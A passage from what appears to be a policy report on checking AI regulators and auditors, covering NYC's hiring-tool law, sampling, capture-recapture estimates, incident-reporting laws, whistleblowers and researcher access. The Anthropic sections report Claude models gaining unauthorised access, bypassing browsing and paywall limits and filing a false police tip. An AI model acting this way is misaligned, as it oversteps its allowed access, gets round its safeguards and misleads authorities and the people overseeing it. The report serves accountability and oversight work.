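The 32 companies in the sample came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Both reviews therefore missed the much larger group of employers that had posted nothing, and neither could correct for that gap.

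### What the city changed

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its complaint instructions, train staff, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to take three steps that would have tested its claim that violations weren't widespread: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without them, and fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found.

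It is hard to tell how many of its promises the city has kept. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026 and has pursued companies much more aggressively. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases about hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but doesn't mention Local Law 144. The New York City Council has ordered research on how hiring tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*). In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still discussed what could happen "if" the department carried out the recommendations.

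Repeating the test calls would be a cheap way to check at least one promise. If three quarters of them are still misdirected, the new instructions and training haven't worked.

### Re-performing an AI regulator's checks

A forum that wants to re-perform an AI regulator's or auditor's work could proceed as follows:

1. Someone outside the overseer draws a random sample from all its closed cases, including those it closed without action.
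2. The overseer hands over the evidence it had at the time. For a model test, this includes the exact version, the settings and the test questions.
3. A second team applies the same written standard without seeing the first result. The comptroller's staff were reviewing the department's evaluation, so they had a reason to look harder for faults.
4. Someone from neither team settles the disagreements, and the forum publishes how many there were and which way they went.

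Like the back-checks in Gujarat, re-performance works best on factual questions, so the forum should count factual errors separately from differences of judgement.

Rechecking a small sample of an overseer's cases can expose carelessness, but it can't prove that the overseer is reliable. If a second team rechecks 30 random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Finding no errors in 100 cases would lower that limit to about 3 per cent.

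An overseer can prevent re-performance by keeping poor records, and a developer can prevent it by deleting the old model or refusing a second round of access. The law or the audit contract should therefore require both to keep the evidence for a fixed period. Even then, re-performance covers only the cases the overseer opened.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many violations nobody has found if two teams search separately.

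Suppose, in an invented case, that a regulator finds 20 violations and a university team finds 30. Six appear on both lists.

1. The university team found six of the regulator's 20 violations, or 30 per cent.
2. If the regulator's violations are typical, the university team found about 30 per cent of all violations.
3. The team's 30 violations are therefore about 30 per cent of the total, which makes the total about 100.

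The calculation in one line is:

> 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

Together the teams found 44 different violations (20 + 30 − 6), so about 56 of the estimated 100 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six matches. With seven matches the estimated total would be 86, and with five it would be 120. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 63 to 164.

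The method assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that a violation on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, some violations are easier to find, so both teams tend to find the same ones. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Suppose another 100 violations are so well hidden that neither team could have found them. The true total is 200, but the calculation still gives 100.

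The estimate can also be too high. If the university team avoids companies that the regulator has already caught, the overlap will be too small. The teams should therefore search the same companies over the same period, use the same definition of a violation and share no leads. Even then, the result is usually best read as a minimum, because hidden violations are hard for both teams to find.

The two reviews in New York can't be used this way. The comptroller's staff deliberately re-examined the department's work, so the lists weren't independent, and the department made only one finding, which is too few for an estimate. Any result would also apply only to the 32 companies. A better design would give the department and a university the same random sample of several hundred employers and have each search for violations without seeing the other's findings.

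Estimates like this would be useful wherever an overseer relies on self-reporting. City & State New York (2026) reports that another audit by the comptroller found the city depends on its agencies to declare the AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that count doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

### Incident reports

Incident reports help a forum check an overseer because they show what went wrong after the overseer did its work. If a model causes a serious incident a month after an auditor approved it, the forum can ask whether the auditor tested for that danger. The forum can also compare when a regulator received a report with when the regulator acted.

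The laws on frontier AI differ in how quickly developers must report and in which workers they protect for speaking up:

| | Usual deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | "Without undue delay" under the AI Act, and 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who report breaches of the Act |
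| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York | 72 hours | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | None specific to frontier AI, but general labour law applies |
| Illinois | 72 hours after learning of the incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | "Covered employees", with an internal reporting process |

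The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns its model was involved. This may explain why a death has a longer deadline than a breach, since a company may need time to establish what part the model played.

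California's reporting duty is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours. In Illinois, the 24-hour report goes to the police or another public safety body, according to Carahsoft.

A forum shouldn't rely on developers alone for these reports. The Illinois Senate Democrats say the state will also set up a way for the public to report, and California's law requires one too. This lets victims come forward when the developer doesn't. But victims can report only what they notice, and they may not know that a model was responsible.

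Narrow definitions also keep incidents out of the reporting system, as with California's law and the Hugging Face breach. Secrecy can keep reports from the people who need them. If only the regulator receives a report, it controls the evidence about its own response. The law should give the forum a confidential copy of each report or let it inspect the full list whenever it chooses.

Public databases provide another list, but they may not be independent of the companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-written entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had itself disclosed those three incidents in July and later found a fourth.

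### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which the company noticed in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

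The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but both searches used AI to look for misconduct by AI, so they may have missed the same incidents. An outside team using a different method would provide better evidence.

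Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to find the missing transcripts before METR had examined them. This is a good reason to arrange such reviews even if the reviewers can read only a small share of the records.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic said it had found only "minimal real-world impact".

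In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for submitting information about unsolved murders. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted the form. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

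ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates, citing the police:

| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their own records, but the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only because Anthropic told them, and they called the delay of over two months "unacceptable".

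A strict reporting deadline would have made little difference. If Anthropic had told the police within 72 hours of discovering the tip, the police would have heard by day 75 instead of day 81. California's 15-day limit wouldn't have required an earlier report. Probably none of the laws in the earlier table would have required a report anyway, because the tip hurt nobody.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a developer that rarely checks its records will have less to report. Lawmakers could require developers to search the logs of any test with live internet access within, say, seven days of the test. Developers could also label their models' traffic so website owners can recognise it.

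Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the report, since the police might otherwise never have found out. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If a company gets only bad publicity for a voluntary disclosure, it has less reason to make another.

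But the report shows how much a company controls when it reports on itself. Anthropic decided what to search for, which cases to describe and how to rate their severity. It left out the names of the organisations and some of the details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but the omissions prevent readers from checking whether the impact was minimal. A regulator or auditor could check by contacting a random sample of the affected organisations in confidence.

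### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal things that no other source will, such as a manager ignoring a warning or an inspector signing off a test that nobody ran. Most whistleblower clauses in AI laws protect people who work for developers, but a forum checking an overseer also needs to hear from the staff of regulators and auditors.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers employees of AI developers and of private auditors who report breaches of the AI Act. Whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If the worker is then dismissed, the employer must prove it had another reason. The AI Office's officials come under the EU's staff regulations instead. These protect an official who goes to the European Parliament, the Court of Auditors or the Ombudsman, but only if the official first told the Commission or the EU's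 anti-fraud office and gave it a reasonable time to act.

The whistleblower protections in California's frontier AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or an accountant who comes across a hidden test result has to rely on other laws. Covered employees can sue over retaliation, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their reports.

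New York's general labour law covers former employees and many individual contractors, but they are usually expected to try to warn the employer before going to a public body. BillTrack50 summarises Illinois's frontier AI law as protecting covered employees but creating no private right to sue, so a worker there might need to use the state's general whistleblower law to get compensation.

Employers can discourage reports without dismissing anyone. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Reporting anonymously is also hard in a small team. If only three people at an auditor worked on a test, their manager can easily guess who reported a problem with it.

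A useful reporting channel leads to somebody outside the overseer, such as an ombudsman or the staff of a parliamentary committee. The recipient should be able to accept confidential documents lawfully and to open an inquiry without revealing that a report prompted it. One person's account may be mistaken or motivated by a grudge, so the recipient should look for records that confirm it. For example, a claim that an auditor skipped a test is easy to check against the developer's access logs.

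### Outside researchers

Outside researchers can study cases that an overseer never opened. Wright and colleagues did this by having students check public websites, a method cheap enough to repeat every year. But it relies on public information, so the students could see that an employer had posted no audit but not whether it used a hiring tool.

Researchers who go further may run into legal trouble. Testing a hiring system for bias, for example, may require fake applicants, which many websites forbid in their terms of use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that researchers who planned to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination wouldn't commit a computer crime just by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

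*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Developers object that criminals could pose as researchers. Having an independent body vet applicants could reduce that risk, and would also stop a company from admitting only researchers it likes.

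Protection from lawsuits doesn't give researchers access to internal data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. A national regulator decides whom to approve, so platforms can't limit access to researchers they favor. The AI Act gives outside researchers no similar right to study general-purpose models.

Their access to unreleased models therefore depends on the developer. In September 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on the disclosure that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had already published a report of unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during its tests, which showed that outside testers could find such behaviour.

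METR's investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents also depends on Anthropic's consent. Their agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. If METR finds something in the seventh week that needs another two months of work, Anthropic can refuse to extend the investigation. An agreement that let METR extend it without Anthropic's approval, up to a fixed limit, would prevent this. It should also let METR disclose that it ran out of time.
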